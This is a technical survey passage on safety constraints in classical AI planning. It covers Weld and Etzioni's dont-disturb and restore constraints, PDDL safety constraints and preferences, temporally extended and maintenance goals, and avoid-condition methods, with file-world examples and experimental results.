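As Weld and Etzioni word it, disavowal can allow a plan that breaks the constraint. Suppose the file world has one more action, `erase(f)`, which removes a file's tape copy, and the user wants disk use below 90% and no copies of either file on tape. One file has to come off the disk and can't stay on tape either, so its contents would be lost. No safe plan exists, and the agent should refuse the request.

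The planner could instead archive the paper, delete it from the disk and then erase the tape copy:

| After | `exists(paper.tex)` | `on-tape(paper.tex)` | `on-tape` ∨ `exists` |
|---|---|---|---|
| *start* | true | false | true |
| `archive(paper.tex)` | true | true | true |
| `rm(paper.tex)` | false | true | true |
| `erase(paper.tex)` | false | false | false |

The deletion passes by evasion, because the paper is on tape when `rm` runs. For `erase(paper.tex)`, the *violation* function returns ¬`exists(paper.tex)`, so the planner needs a repair. The disavowal rule allows the action because its effect, that the paper is not on tape, was already true in the initial state. Erasing the log's tape copy is harmless because the log is still on the disk. The final state satisfies the user's goal but contains no copy of the paper.

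The rule is reliable when the constraint consists of a single fact, because if the effect was already true at the start, the constraint was already false. It fails when "or" joins several facts, because another of those facts may have kept the constraint true. The planner should instead check whether the constraint itself was false for that file at the start, as Weld and Etzioni do in their procedure for restore constraints. With this test, the planner could not disavow `erase(paper.tex)`. It would have to ensure that the paper was still on the disk after the erasure, and since it can't, it would reject the action.

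### What the test costs

One call to *violation* takes time O(*ec*), where *e* is the number of facts that the action's effects change and *c* is the number of facts, plain or negated, in the constraint. For `rm(paper.tex)` and the tape constraint, *e* is 3 and *c* is 2, so the planner makes about six comparisons. It runs the test only when it adds an action to the plan. The repairs are also cheap:

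| Repair | Time |
|---|---|
| Disavow | linear in the size of the initial state |
| Confront | linear in the size of the condition *S* |
| Evade | the time needed for goal regression |
| Refuse | constant |

A partial-order planner often adds an action before deciding which object it applies to. For instance, it may put `rm(?f)` into the plan and choose the file later. If a constraint protects only `paper.tex`, the test has to allow for the possibility that `?f` will be that file. Weld and Etzioni warn that the result may be too cautious. Any plan the planner returns is still safe, but it may miss other safe plans, such as one that deletes `old.log`. They believed that removing this limitation would make the test take exponential time in the worst case.

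They found it harder to estimate how the constraints affect the number of plans the planner has to examine. A refusal removes an option, which can speed up the search. The other repairs keep the option, but confrontation and evasion can add subgoals that require more actions. The safe plan may also be much longer than the unsafe one. If a planner has three options at each step and the shortest plan takes five steps, it may have to examine 3⁵ = 243 sequences. If the constraints leave two options at each step but the shortest safe plan takes ten steps, the number rises to 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

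Weld and Etzioni also point out that the search may never halt. This weakens the promise that a safe agent will refuse a harmful order. The planner can reject a single action immediately, but it can reject the user's request only after ruling out every way of carrying it out. If it can always extend an unfinished plan with one more action, it may keep planning indefinitely and never refuse. In practice someone would have to set a time limit, and reaching that limit wouldn't show whether a safe plan exists.

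Weld and Etzioni supported their claims about efficiency with analysis and reported no experiments. Penberthy and Weld had reported tests of UCPOP on six small problems. It solved a version of the briefcase problem in about half a second on an IBM workstation, after considering 12 partial plans, and took 2.4 seconds on the slowest problem. None of these tests included a dont-disturb constraint.

*A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, July 1994) described a working softbot that could find people's e-mail addresses and send them documents. Etzioni and Weld compared it to a table saw, which is useful but can slice through a tendon, and saw its ability to plan as the greatest danger. They wanted the softbot to refuse to make destructive changes and mentioned dont-disturb as a way to do this, but called the ideas "preliminary and as yet unimplemented".

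### Safety constraints in PDDL

Four years later, a version of the constraint became part of the Planning Domain Definition Language, a common notation for planning problems. Ghallab, Knoblock, Wilkins and colleagues (1998) defined the language in *PDDL*, whose twelve authors included Weld, Golden and Penberthy. The language allows a domain to include "safety constraints", which the manual illustrates with the tape example. The manual also repeats the rule that the agent must avoid new violations but need not repair old ones.

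The timing is different, however, because a PDDL safety constraint may be false during the plan as long as it is true again at the end. This makes little difference for `rm`, because no action in the file world restores a deleted file, so the agent still has to archive the file first. The requirement is much weaker for reversible changes. An agent could make a private file readable, do some other work and then protect the file again, and anybody could read it in the meantime.

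The PDDL version of the tape example is also a single sentence about all objects, requiring each to be a file or have a copy on tape. If the domain includes a printer, the sentence is false from the start, because a printer is not a file and has no copy on tape. A planner that just evaluated the sentence at the end of each plan would reject every plan that left the printer as it was. To follow the manual's rule about new violations, the planner would have to check each object separately and compare the result with the initial state, as the 1994 definition does.

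The feature has had little use. An online guide to the language, planning.wiki, rates the group of features that includes safety constraints "Poor/None" for planner support and "Rare/None" for usage.

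## Restore constraints and the order of priority

A dont-disturb constraint on `compressed(f)` forbids uncompressing the file `f`, even briefly to print it. For users who only want the file compressed again afterwards, Weld and Etzioni added a weaker constraint called *restore*, which applies only to the final state. They wanted agents to hang up phones, close drawers and put utensils back. They called an agent *tidy* if it guarantees that it will respect all its restore constraints.

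In the notation used for dont-disturb, where *W*ₙ is the state after the last action, a plan satisfies restore(*C*) with respect to a goal *G* if, for every substitution θ,

if *W*₀ ⊨ *C*θ, then *W*ₙ ⊨ *C*θ or *G* ⊨ ¬*C*θ.

Under restore(`compressed(f)`), a file that was compressed at the start must be compressed at the end, unless the goal requires otherwise. As with dont-disturb, the agent can ignore existing violations, including any file it left uncompressed after an earlier job.

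### Which instruction gives way

Weld and Etzioni ranked dont-disturb constraints above the user's goal, and the goal above restore constraints. In the file world, only deleting a file can bring disk use below 90%, so an agent asked to achieve `disk-low` must refuse if the constraint is dont-disturb(`exists(f)`). Under restore(`exists(f)`), it deletes a file and leaves it deleted, because no action in that world brings a file back.

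Restore can also conflict with dont-disturb. Suppose disk use starts below 90%, the user wants `disk-low` restored after every job, and the softbot has to fetch a very large file that pushes disk use above that limit. Deleting the new file would defeat the request. If the tape drive is broken and none of the old files has a tape copy, the constraint dont-disturb(`on-tape(f)` ∨ `exists(f)`) forbids deleting any of them. The softbot should then fetch the file and leave disk use above 90%.

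The formula covers fewer conflicts than the ranking does. Weld and Etzioni explain the ranking with a command that the agent can carry out only by leaving some file uncompressed, and they want the agent to obey. But under the formula, the agent may leave a condition unrestored only if the goal logically entails that the condition is false, as when the user asks for `paper.tex` to be uncompressed. The goal `disk-low` does not entail that any particular file is gone, so deleting `old.log` violates restore(`exists(f)`), even though under the ranking the agent should delete it. In practice the planner enforces the ranking by giving up on clean-up it cannot achieve.

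### Planning first, cleaning up afterwards

The planner works in two phases. In the first it looks for a plan that achieves the goal and respects the dont-disturb constraints, and ignores tidiness entirely. In the second it goes through the actions of that plan and compares their effects with the restore constraints, using the same *violation* test as for dont-disturb. When an effect could break a constraint, the planner responds in one of three ways:

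- If the effect concerns a particular object for which the condition was false at the start, the planner does nothing.
- If the condition was true of that object at the start, the planner adds it to the plan as a clean-up goal.
- If the effect covers many objects at once, the planner adds a clean-up goal for each object of which the condition was true at the start.

It then extends the existing plan to meet these new goals. If it runs out of ways to achieve one of them, it abandons that goal and tries the next.

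Suppose `paper.tex` is compressed, the user wants it printed, and the constraint is `restore(compressed(f))`. In the first phase, the planner picks `print(paper.tex)` and adds `uncompress(paper.tex)` because printing requires an uncompressed file. In the second phase, it finds that uncompressing the file violates the constraint. Because the file was compressed at the start, `compressed(paper.tex)` becomes a clean-up goal.

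The planner cannot link this fact from *start* to *end*, because `uncompress` would threaten the link and has no conditional effect to block. Instead, it adds `compress(paper.tex)`. This action threatens the link from `uncompress` to `print`, since printing needs the file uncompressed. The planner resolves the threat by ordering `compress` after `print`, so the finished plan is to uncompress, print and then compress.

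The planner also has to test the actions it adds to clean up. In Weld and Etzioni's example, wiping a countertop drops crumbs on a floor that was clean. The planner can sweep the floor afterwards or catch the crumbs as they fall.

### When the first phase picks the wrong action

The method can fail to find a tidy plan when one exists. Weld and Etzioni describe a goal that either of two actions, *Ax* and *Ay*, can safely achieve. *Ax* breaks a restore constraint that no other action can repair, while *Ay* breaks no constraints. If the planner picks *Ax* in the first phase, the clean-up in the second phase fails.

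This can happen in the file world if the user protects the paper with restore(`exists(paper.tex)`) and asks for `disk-low`. The first phase ignores the restore constraint, so it may choose `rm(paper.tex)`. The second phase adds `exists(paper.tex)` as a clean-up goal, but abandons the goal because no action achieves it. The softbot then deletes the paper, although deleting `old.log` would have satisfied both the goal and the constraint. Restore is therefore a poor way to protect anything the agent cannot put back. A dont-disturb constraint would have prevented the deletion, because the planner tests it before adding an action.

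Weld and Etzioni considered having the planner revisit its first-phase choices when clean-up failed. The planner would then find *Ay*, but it might have to search every way of achieving the goal before concluding that none is tidy. They had rejected utility functions partly to avoid that kind of search.

Weld and Etzioni reported that the problem did not arise in the cases they had investigated, such as a software agent that searches old mail files for a message and then recompresses them. They probably worked these cases out on paper, since they described their safety ideas as unimplemented that July. They said tidiness is often easy because most actions in software and kitchens are reversible and clean-up goals rarely interfere with each other.

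The second reason relies on serializability. A set of goals is *serializable* if a planner can achieve them one at a time in some order without backtracking over earlier progress. It is *trivially serializable* if every order works. The goals of printing a compressed file and having it compressed at the end are serializable, but not trivially. A planner that started with the compression goal would link it from *start* to *end*, then have to give up that link to plan the printing. The two-phase method avoids this by always planning the printing first.

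Weld and Etzioni conjectured that for a partial-order planner, most clean-up goals are trivially serializable with respect to each other. Recompressing ten mail files is a clear example, since any order works. Even wiping the countertop and sweeping the floor may cause little trouble, because the planner can plan the sweeping first and later order it after the wiping.

If both conditions hold, the method always produces a tidy plan, and the extra work grows only in proportion to the length of the original plan. But if a clean-up goal is impossible, the planner may search for a solution forever. A time limit would do less harm here than in the search for a safe plan, because the planner already has a plan that achieves the user's goal.

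Whether goals are trivially serializable also depends on the planner. *Subgoal Interactions and Planner Selection* defines the property relative to the class of partial plans that a planner produces. Anthony Barrett and Weld built artificial domains to study serializability, in which a partial-order planner called SNLP consistently outperformed two planners that fix the order of their actions. In response, *Linkability* presented domains in which PRODIGY 4.0, which also fixes the order of its actions, consistently outperformed SNLP. Together, these results make it risky to assume that a partial-order planner will handle clean-up goals easily, although neither result concerns such goals directly.

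### Actions that cannot be undone

Planning researchers had sometimes assumed that actions are reversible. *An Analysis of Conjunctive Goal Planning* (1986), for instance, assumes this throughout its theory of how goals interact. Weld and Etzioni made the weaker claim that most actions are reversible, but a single irreversible action can prevent the clean-up.

Cloud administrators control rented virtual machines and disks with commands, some of which are very destructive. Weber, Wada and colleagues warn in *Supporting Undoability in Systems Operations* (2013) that deleting a virtual disk by mistake destroys all the data on it.

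Suppose an account allows only one disk, and the user asks for a test that needs an empty one. A restore constraint protects the data on the existing disk. The first phase produces a plan to delete that disk, create an empty one and run the test. The second phase adds a clean-up goal to have the data on a disk again. Nothing can recover the data after the deletion, but the planner can still insert an action before it. In a presentation, NICTA (2013), the Australian research institute behind the project, listed cloud commands that include taking a snapshot of a disk and creating a disk from a snapshot. The planner can therefore take a snapshot before the deletion and replace the test disk with a copy of the original after the test.

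This only works if the agent finishes planning before it acts. Etzioni's softbot Rodney sometimes executed steps while still planning, and if it had already deleted the disk, there would be nothing left to copy. The description of the world also has to include the data. If it records only that a disk exists, a new empty disk would satisfy the clean-up goal.

Weber and colleagues built a prototype that checks in advance to what extent each command can be undone and explains what prevents an undo. It can warn administrators before they use an irreversible command, and it uses a planner to find a way back to an earlier state. NICTA's presentation also proposed replacing irreversible commands with a "pseudo-do" operation, whose changes take effect only after a separate "commit" command, so the administrator can cancel them before then.

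Daum, Torralba and colleagues (2016) developed a more general test in *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning*. They call an action undoable if, whenever an agent uses it in a reachable state, some plan then leads back to exactly that state. The plan can take more than one action. In ZenoTravel, a standard planning benchmark about air travel, undoing a flight requires refuelling, flying back and refuelling again. In the Movie benchmark, no plan can undo rewinding the film, because no action removes the fact that it has been rewound.

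Restore constraints often require less than a return to the exact original state. Rewinding the film also changes the counter, which the agent can reset to zero. Daum and colleagues call an action *rectifiable* if the agent can always return to a state in which everything that was true before is true again, even if some new facts are also true. Rewinding is rectifiable, so an agent could always satisfy a restore constraint on the counter.

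Their test translates the question into a planning problem with an unknown starting state, in which the undo plan can observe facts and branch on them. They found that existing planners could often solve these problems, but some domains were too large. They also describe a stricter approach from spacecraft control, where a 1997 planner could use irreversible actions only to repair failures.

Even if actions are reversible, there may be no tidy plan, because undoing them may also undo the goal. Suppose the file world had an action that copied a file back from tape and filled the disk again. The agent could then undo the deletion of any file that had a copy on tape. But to achieve the goal `disk-low`, it would still have to leave one file deleted, despite the constraint restore(`exists(f)`).

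Weld and Etzioni were confident that most messes are reversible partly because of work on environments that people or agents have made easier to act in. In *Learning and Enforcement*, Hammond (1990) examined how an agent might impose order on its surroundings to improve its planning and learning. In *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity*, Hammond and Converse (1991) pointed out that an agent can create and maintain regularities as well as discover them. For example, a cook who always puts the pan back on its hook doesn't need to look for it.

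Weld and Etzioni cite the "clean up plans" in a later article by Hammond, Converse and Joshua Grass, on the stabilization of environments, as a precursor of restore. Hammond's agents keep order to make their own later activity easier, whereas restore serves the user's preferences. Weld and Etzioni also count dishwashers and reversible commands as ways of stabilizing an environment, and NICTA's "pseudo-do" operation fits that description well.

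### Thrift and vigilance

Restore makes no sense for resources that a task has to use up. Weld and Etzioni's example is an omelette, which requires broken eggs. A restore constraint on whole eggs would not limit the waste, because the agent would abandon the clean-up goals whether it broke two eggs or twelve. They suggested marking valuable resources with a third constraint, `min-consume`, which would require a *thrifty* agent to use as little as possible. But the agent might have to examine every plan that achieves the goal to find the thriftiest one, a problem they left to future work on resource management. Etzioni and Weld's softbot article of the same year says only that an agent should "limit" its use of resources, and a planner could check a fixed limit for each plan separately.

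Weld and Etzioni also proposed vigilance for restore, using an extra argument that specifies whose actions the constraint covers. With the argument `Sam`, the agent would try to prevent Sam's safety violations and clean up after him. They saw a primitive form of vigilance in programs that ask users whether they really want to delete all their files.

Such an agent would annoy users and neglect its work to look for dangers. It also would not know what Sam is trying to do. If he uncompresses a file to work on it, the agent may compress it again while he is still reading, so it would need some way to tell when he had finished. Etzioni and Weld nonetheless listed vigilance among the qualities they wanted in a softbot, and described it as blocking human actions that have unintended consequences.

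### What the softbots could do

The softbots described in 1994 had some features related to restore, but not restore itself. Etzioni, Lesh and Segal reported in *Building Softbots for UNIX (Preliminary Report)* that they had described more than forty UNIX commands for Rodney's planner. Rodney accepted `hands-off` goals, and a separate program above the planner handled `maintain` goals, conditions that Rodney should constantly try to keep true. A `maintain` goal would be a poor substitute for restore(`compressed(f)`), because Rodney might recompress the file before printing it.

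Incomplete knowledge would also have made restore difficult to add. The method requires knowing whether a condition was true at the start, and a softbot that uncompresses every file in an unfamiliar directory may have no record of which ones to compress again unless it inspects the directory first. Etzioni and Weld wrote that their softbot could detect when it had complete information about a particular place, so it could have kept such a record for a directory it had listed. The 1994 definition does not require this inspection, because restore, like dont-disturb, does not cover facts missing from the initial description.

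## Goals that must hold throughout a plan

In 1994, Weld and Etzioni rejected temporal logic because they thought an agent would have to prove each action harmless before taking it. Two years later, Fahiem Bacchus and Froduald Kabanza described a way to plan with temporal formulas without such proofs. They treated a goal as a description of acceptable sequences of states, rather than of acceptable final states as earlier planners had. These goals, called temporally extended goals, could include deadlines, conditions to avoid and conditions to maintain.

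### Carrying a formula through the plan

Bacchus and Kabanza's planner, TLPlan, searches forwards from the initial state, so it has a complete description of every state it reaches. Alongside each state it keeps a formula that the rest of the plan still has to satisfy. It updates this formula by *progression*, which uses a few simple rules:

- A formula with no temporal operators becomes *true* or *false*, depending on the current state.
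- "Always φ" becomes "(φ, progressed) and always φ".
- "Eventually φ" becomes "(φ, progressed) or eventually φ".

If the result is *false*, no continuation of the plan can satisfy the goal, and the planner abandons that branch.

Take the file world and let *C* stand for `on-tape(paper.tex)` ∨ `exists(paper.tex)`. The goal is "always *C* and eventually `disk-low`". For the plan that archives the paper and then deletes it, progression goes as follows:

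| State | *C* | `disk-low` | What the rest of the plan must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *start* | true | false | always *C* and eventually `disk-low` |
| after `archive(paper.tex)` | true | false | always *C* and eventually `disk-low` |
| after `rm(paper.tex)` | true | true | always *C* |

The "eventually" part is satisfied in the third state and drops out of the formula. Because "always *C*" never drops out, TLPlan treats the last state as if it lasted forever. *C* is true in that state, so TLPlan accepts the plan. If the planner tries `rm(paper.tex)` first, *C* is false in the second state, so the formula becomes "false and always *C*" and TLPlan abandons the branch.

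Progression also rules out a plan that Weld and Etzioni's disavowal rule allowed, in which the planner archives the paper, deletes it and then erases the tape copy. TLPlan would discard this plan because *C* is false after the erasure. A forward planner can evaluate the whole condition in each new state, so it doesn't need a *violation* test or the four repairs. However, it is less focused than a partial-order planner, since it may have to consider every applicable action, including those on unrelated files.

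Progression also doesn't guide the planner toward satisfying the formula. It cuts off plans that break an "always" condition, but "eventually `disk-low`" stays in the formula until some action happens to satisfy it. Baier and McIlraith, in *Planning with First-Order Temporally Extended Goals Using Heuristic Search* (2006), translated the temporal formula into an automaton and built the automaton into the planning problem. This produces a classical problem, so a planner can use the usual heuristics, which estimate how far a state is from the goal. They reported that this consistently outperformed TLPlan on standard benchmarks, often by orders of magnitude.

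### Constraints and preferences in PDDL3

Temporal conditions entered the standard planning language with its third version. Gerevini and Long (2005), in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, proposed it for the fifth International Planning Competition, partly because earlier competitions had rewarded speed much more than the quality of plans. To keep the language manageable for the competitors, they left out arbitrary nesting of temporal operators and offered a fixed set. These are some of them, with examples from the file world:

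| Operator | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `always` φ | φ is true in every state, including the first | `paper.tex` always has a copy somewhere |
| `sometime` φ | φ is true in at least one state | `paper.tex` is compressed at some point |
| `at-most-once` φ | φ is true during at most one unbroken stretch | `paper.tex` is compressed only once |
| `sometime-before` φ ψ | if φ is ever true, ψ was true in an earlier state | `paper.tex` is printed before it leaves the disk |
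| `hold-during` *t*₁ *t*₂ φ | φ is true from *t*₁ until *t*₂ | disk use stays below 97% during the backup |
| `at end` φ | φ is true in the final state | `disk-low` |

The backup example is one of Drummond's behavioural constraints from 1989, which now takes a single line.

A user can attach constraints to one problem or put them in the domain file, where they apply to every problem in that domain. Gerevini and Long intended the second option for safety conditions, laws and operating procedures, which a plan could physically break but must not. Weld and Etzioni wanted people to use dont-disturb in the same way.

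Any constraint or goal can also be a *preference*. A plan that violates a preference is still valid, but it scores worse. The user gives each preference a weight, and the planner tries to minimize the weighted total of violations, possibly together with other quantities such as fuel use. Gerevini and Long give an example very close to a restore constraint, in which all trucks should be clean and back where they started at the end of the plan.

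Weights allow the trade-offs that Weld and Etzioni had given up. A user could give a dissertation a weight of 1,000 and a scratch file a weight of 1, and the planner would sacrifice the scratch file first.

### Translating dont-disturb and restore

Both 1994 constraints have close equivalents in PDDL3. These equivalents are derived from the two sets of definitions, not taken from either paper.

A constraint dont-disturb(*C*) amounts to a hard constraint

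`always` *C*θ, for every substitution θ with *W*₀ ⊨ *C*θ.

The 1994 definition requires each such *C*θ to be true in the states *W*₁ to *W*ₙ. The `always` operator also covers *W*₀, but each *C*θ was selected because it is true there, so the two versions allow the same plans. In the file world, both files have a copy somewhere at the start, so the tape constraint becomes two `always` constraints, one for each file.

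The selection is essential because no plan can satisfy an `always` constraint that is false in the first state. In Weld and Etzioni's example, Gore's `.plan` file is already readable when the agent starts work. An `always` constraint requiring that file to be read-protected would therefore make every job impossible, including jobs that had nothing to do with Gore's files.

A rule written in the domain file has to apply to many different initial states, so its author can't do the selecting in advance. One solution is to add a fluent `kept(f)` that no action changes, and have a small program make it true of every file that satisfies *C* at the start of a job. The domain file then needs only one constraint:

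`always` (for all *f*: if `kept(f)`, then *C*(*f*)).

This covers any number of files, and it leaves the agent free to delete temporary files that it created during the job.

A constraint restore(*C*) becomes a set of preferences, one `at end` *C*θ for every θ with *W*₀ ⊨ *C*θ. Suppose *m* of these instances contradict the goal. Any plan that reaches the goal must violate those *m* preferences, and it satisfies restore(*C*) as Weld and Etzioni defined it exactly when it violates no others. A planner that minimizes violations will therefore find a plan that reaches the goal and satisfies restore(*C*) whenever one exists.

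The table below applies this to the file world, with the tape constraint as dont-disturb, restore(`exists(f)`) as two preferences, and the goal `disk-low`:

| Plan | Tape constraint | Violated preferences |
|---|---|---|
| `rm(paper.tex)` | broken, so the plan is invalid | – |
| `rm(old.log)` | kept | 1 |
| `archive(paper.tex)`, `rm(paper.tex)` | kept | 1 |
| `archive(paper.tex)`, `rm(paper.tex)`, `rm(old.log)` | kept | 2 |

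The goal requires deleting a file, so every plan has at least one violation. Under the 1994 formula, all the valid plans violate restore, even though Weld and Etzioni wanted the goal to take priority. The preferences give the goal priority directly, and they also rank deleting two files as worse than deleting one.

They do so only if each file has its own preference. In Gerevini and Long's example, a single preference that *all* tourists visit Paris is violated once whether one tourist misses it or fifty do, while separate preferences are violated once for each tourist who misses it. Similarly, the first deletion would violate a single preference that all files still exist, and later deletions would add no further penalty.

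The translation also reproduces the 1994 order of priority. The agent has to refuse a goal that conflicts with the hard constraints, because no valid plan exists, but it goes ahead if the goal conflicts only with the preferences.

With preferences instead of a two-phase method for restore, a planner that minimizes violations avoids the untidy choices that the first phase could make. But it has to search for a best plan, which Weld and Etzioni wanted to avoid. If it stops at the first valid plan, that plan may include no steps to tidy up.

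### When the agent is not the only one making changes

In a classical world, an `always` condition that is true at the start stays true unless the agent breaks it. An agent with a maintenance goal usually has to cope with other causes of change too, such as other users filling the disk. *On Proactivity and Maintenance Goals* (Duff, Harland and Thangarajah, 2006) distinguishes two ways an agent can treat such a goal. A *reactive* agent waits until the condition fails and then acts to restore it. A *proactive* agent also looks ahead, and changes its plans if they would make the condition fail.

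Suppose an agent has to keep disk use below 97%, and the user asks it to fetch a large file. A reactive agent fetches the file, finds the disk at 98% and then clears some space. A proactive agent predicts the breach and clears space first. The reactive approach is simpler and often good enough, but it is a bad choice if the breach does immediate damage, for example if a backup fails because the disk is full, or if the agent can't repair the breach.

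By this distinction, dont-disturb is purely preventive, while restore allows a breach but requires the agent to plan the repair in advance. Rodney's goal of keeping a shared directory readable was closer to the reactive kind.

Even a cautious agent can't always prevent a maintenance goal from being violated. *The Planning Spectrum* (Pistore and Vardi, 2007) gives the example of a blocks world where putting a block on a tower may knock the tower down, and so may waiting, because somebody may bump the table. Doing nothing satisfies every don't-disturb constraint in a static world, but it is risky here, and no plan can guarantee that a tower always stands.

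A *weak* plan gives little assurance because it only has to succeed if every outcome is favourable. Pistore and Vardi looked for requirements between this and a *strong* plan, which has to succeed whatever happens. They imagined two players taking turns to choose the outcomes of actions, one hostile to the goal and one friendly. The players could alternate in infinitely many patterns, but Pistore and Vardi proved that only eight produce different requirements. One of these requires that the friendly player can still bring about success whatever the hostile player has done so far. The time their planning algorithm needs grows doubly exponentially with the length of the goal formula.

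Baral, Eiter and colleagues (2008) proposed a different compromise, *k-maintainability*, in *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment*. They considered "always φ" too strict for an agent whose surroundings can interfere, while "φ will always become true again eventually" sets no time limit. A policy assigns an action to each state. A condition is *k*-maintainable if the agent has a policy that, from any state the agent and its surroundings might together produce, makes the condition true within *k* steps, provided that nothing interferes during those steps.

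For example, suppose both files in the file world should be readable, other users may make either one unreadable at any moment, and the agent can repair one file per step. In the worst case both files are unreadable, so the condition is 2-maintainable but not 1-maintainable. A command that repairs the whole directory at once would make it 1-maintainable. If other users could also delete the files, the condition would not be maintainable for any *k*, because no action restores a deleted file.

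The number *k* thus measures how long the agent needs without interference. If other users change the permissions faster than the agent can repair them, the files may never both be readable, and the definition provides no guarantee in that case.

Baral and colleagues gave an algorithm that finds a suitable policy, or establishes that none exists, in time polynomial in the number of states. This works well for small systems, but the number of states can be exponential in the number of fluents, and the original file world already has 512 states.

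### Learning which states are doomed

In worlds that only the agent changes, a planner can enforce an `always` condition by discarding every state that violates it. The planner may still waste a lot of time in states that satisfy the condition but from which every route to the goal violates it. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) presents ways to recognize such states early. An *avoid condition* is a formula that must stay false throughout the plan. A set of dont-disturb constraints is easy to express as an avoid condition. In the file world, for example, the agent must avoid every state in which a file that had a copy at the start has none.

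The main method of Steinmetz and colleagues builds on traps, which Lipovetzky, Muise and Geffner (2016) developed for ordinary planning in *Traps, invariants, and dead-ends*. A trap is a condition that stays true in every later state once it becomes true. If no goal state satisfies it, a planner that enters the trap can never reach the goal. Steinmetz and colleagues loosened the definition for avoid conditions, so that a trap may contain goal states and plans may leave it, as long as those goal states and exits violate the avoid condition.

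An impossible request from the file world shows how this works. With the extra action `erase(f)`, which removes a tape copy, the user wants disk use below 90% and no copy of either file on tape. Consider the set of all states in which at least one of these three facts is true:

- `disk-low` is false.
- `paper.tex` is not on the disk.
- `old.log` is not on the disk.

The initial state belongs to this set because `disk-low` is false. Only deleting a file from the disk can make `disk-low` true, and no action brings a file back, so the agent never leaves the set. In any goal state in the set, `disk-low` is true, so at least one file is off the disk, and the goal rules out a tape copy of that file. Every goal state the agent can reach has therefore lost a file, and the agent can refuse the request without searching.

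A planner that only discards forbidden states needs much more search to reach the same answer. Each file can be in ten permitted combinations of disk, tape, compression and printing. With two files, the planner may have to visit all 100 combined states before it gives up, and each additional file multiplies that number by ten.

Steinmetz and colleagues found traps in two ways. One method computes them before the search, starting with all combinations of *k* facts and repeatedly removing those that break the definition. The other learns them during the search. When the planner has exhausted every way out of a group of states, this method looks for the facts responsible. For each of those states, it starts with a single fact that contradicts the goal and adds more facts from the state only as the definition requires. The resulting condition usually contains few facts, so it may also rule out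 many states the planner has never visited.

Another method uses abstraction to merge states into large blocks. The planner can discard a block if every path from it to the goal passes through a block containing only forbidden states.

### The 2022 experiment

Steinmetz and colleagues used two kinds of problem in their experiment. For the first, they took six existing benchmark domains, including lifts with rules about who may ride together, and separated out avoid conditions that the original authors had built into the action descriptions. For the second, they took four transport domains and forbade certain combinations of two or three road segments. A program found an allowed plan, forbade a random combination of roads from that plan, and repeated this until no allowed plan was left. That produced an unsolvable problem, and removing the last prohibition produced a solvable one.

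Each planner had 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory per problem. The table shows how many problems each method solved. In the last column, solving a problem means proving that no allowed plan exists.

| Method | Any plan (573 problems) | Cheapest plan (573) | Proof that no plan exists (290) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the condition to every action's preconditions | 43 | 34 | 37 |
| Discarding forbidden states | 271 | 192 | 83 |
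| Learned traps | 269 | 194 | 107 |
| Precomputed traps of two facts | 279 | 196 | 125 |
| Learned traps, starting from precomputed ones | 279 | 198 | 139 |

On solvable problems, the simplest method did almost as well as the best one. Learning helped little on these problems because the planner rarely exhausted every way out of a group of states, so it had few failures to learn from. In three of the six older domains, the only doomed states were the forbidden ones, so prediction added computation without any benefit.

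On unsolvable problems, the traps greatly reduced the search. The combined method visited about 216 times fewer states than plain discarding (geometric mean), and 36 million times fewer in the most extreme case. The road problems were designed to make the avoid condition decisive, so these factors probably overstate the benefit in ordinary use. Still, an agent that should refuse unsafe orders needs to be able to prove that a problem is unsolvable, and even the best method failed to do so within half an hour for more than half of the unsolvable problems.

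The abstraction methods did no better than plain discarding on solvable problems, and the best of them proved 101 problems unsolvable.

### Compiling the constraints into the actions

The poor results in the first row of the table come from the way the planner's translator handles preconditions, which affects don't-disturb constraints too. The translator rewrites every action's preconditions as a list of alternatives, each a conjunction of facts. The tape constraint requires every file to be on the disk *or* on tape, so two files give four alternatives and twenty files give more than a million.

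Regression, which Weld and Etzioni's planner used for its *evade* repair, adds less because it gives each action only the precondition needed to keep the constraint true. The TCORE compiler, which Luigi Bonassi and colleagues published in 2021, uses regression. For the tape constraint, it gives `rm(paper.tex)` the precondition `on-tape(paper.tex)`. It gives `erase(paper.tex)` the precondition `exists(paper.tex)`, which again closes the gap in disavowal. Actions such as `compress` don't affect the constraint and need no change.

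TCORE has to write out every action for every combination of objects before it starts. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) presents two compilers that keep the variables in the action descriptions. LiftedTCORE applies regression to these actions. LCC adds the same preconditions to all actions instead of using regression, so it detects a violation one step late. After an unsafe deletion in the file world, the planner would be unable to take any further action, including the special final action that every plan must end with.

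Mantenoglou and colleagues tested the compilers on 280 problems from the seven domains of the latest International Planning Competition, to which they had added constraints that got in the way of an optimal plan. They gave the translated problems to LAMA, a well-established planner, with a limit of 30 minutes and 8 GB, and stopped at the first plan it found:

| Compiler | Simple constraints (140 problems) | Constraints with "for all" or "there is" (140) | Total (280) |
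|---|---|---|---|
| LCC | 133 | 113 | 246 |
| TCORE | 132 | 113 | 245 |
| LiftedTCORE | 133 | 105 | 238 |
| LTL-C | 91 | 67 | 158 |

LTL-C, Baier and McIlraith's 2006 compiler, doesn't support two of the seven domains, so its total number of solved problems understates its performance. On the 200 problems from the other five domains, it solved 158, while LCC and TCORE each solved 173.

The new compilers' main advantage is that they produce far fewer actions, seven or eight compared with TCORE's average of about 21,000 and maximum of 411,000. But LAMA expands these into individual actions anyway, so the smaller descriptions helped it solve few additional problems. LCC's one-step delay could also enlarge the search. In one domain with quantified constraints, LAMA examined about 408,000 states on average after LCC's translation and 224 after LiftedTCORE's, although it still solved two more problems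 with LCC's.

LCC treats an `always` constraint in nearly the same way as the method that solved only 43 of 573 problems in 2022. Their results probably differ because of the size of the formulas. In problems with quantified constraints, the largest formula that LCC introduced had 18 atoms on average, while the 2022 avoid conditions often expanded into very large formulas.

These results suggest that planners can now handle a moderate number of hard constraints well, at least when any valid plan will do. Similar translations for preferences let ordinary planners compete with specialized ones. Long lists of constraints are harder. When Mantenoglou and colleagues ran their compilers on an older set of problems with hundreds of constraints each, TCORE did best, because each constraint affects only a few individual actions and TCORE leaves the rest unchanged. Don't-disturb constraints written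 out file by file would produce problems of this kind. A single constraint over all `kept` files makes the written problem shorter, but a planner that works with individual objects still has to expand it into one constraint per file.

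## Why listing what must not change repeats the frame problem

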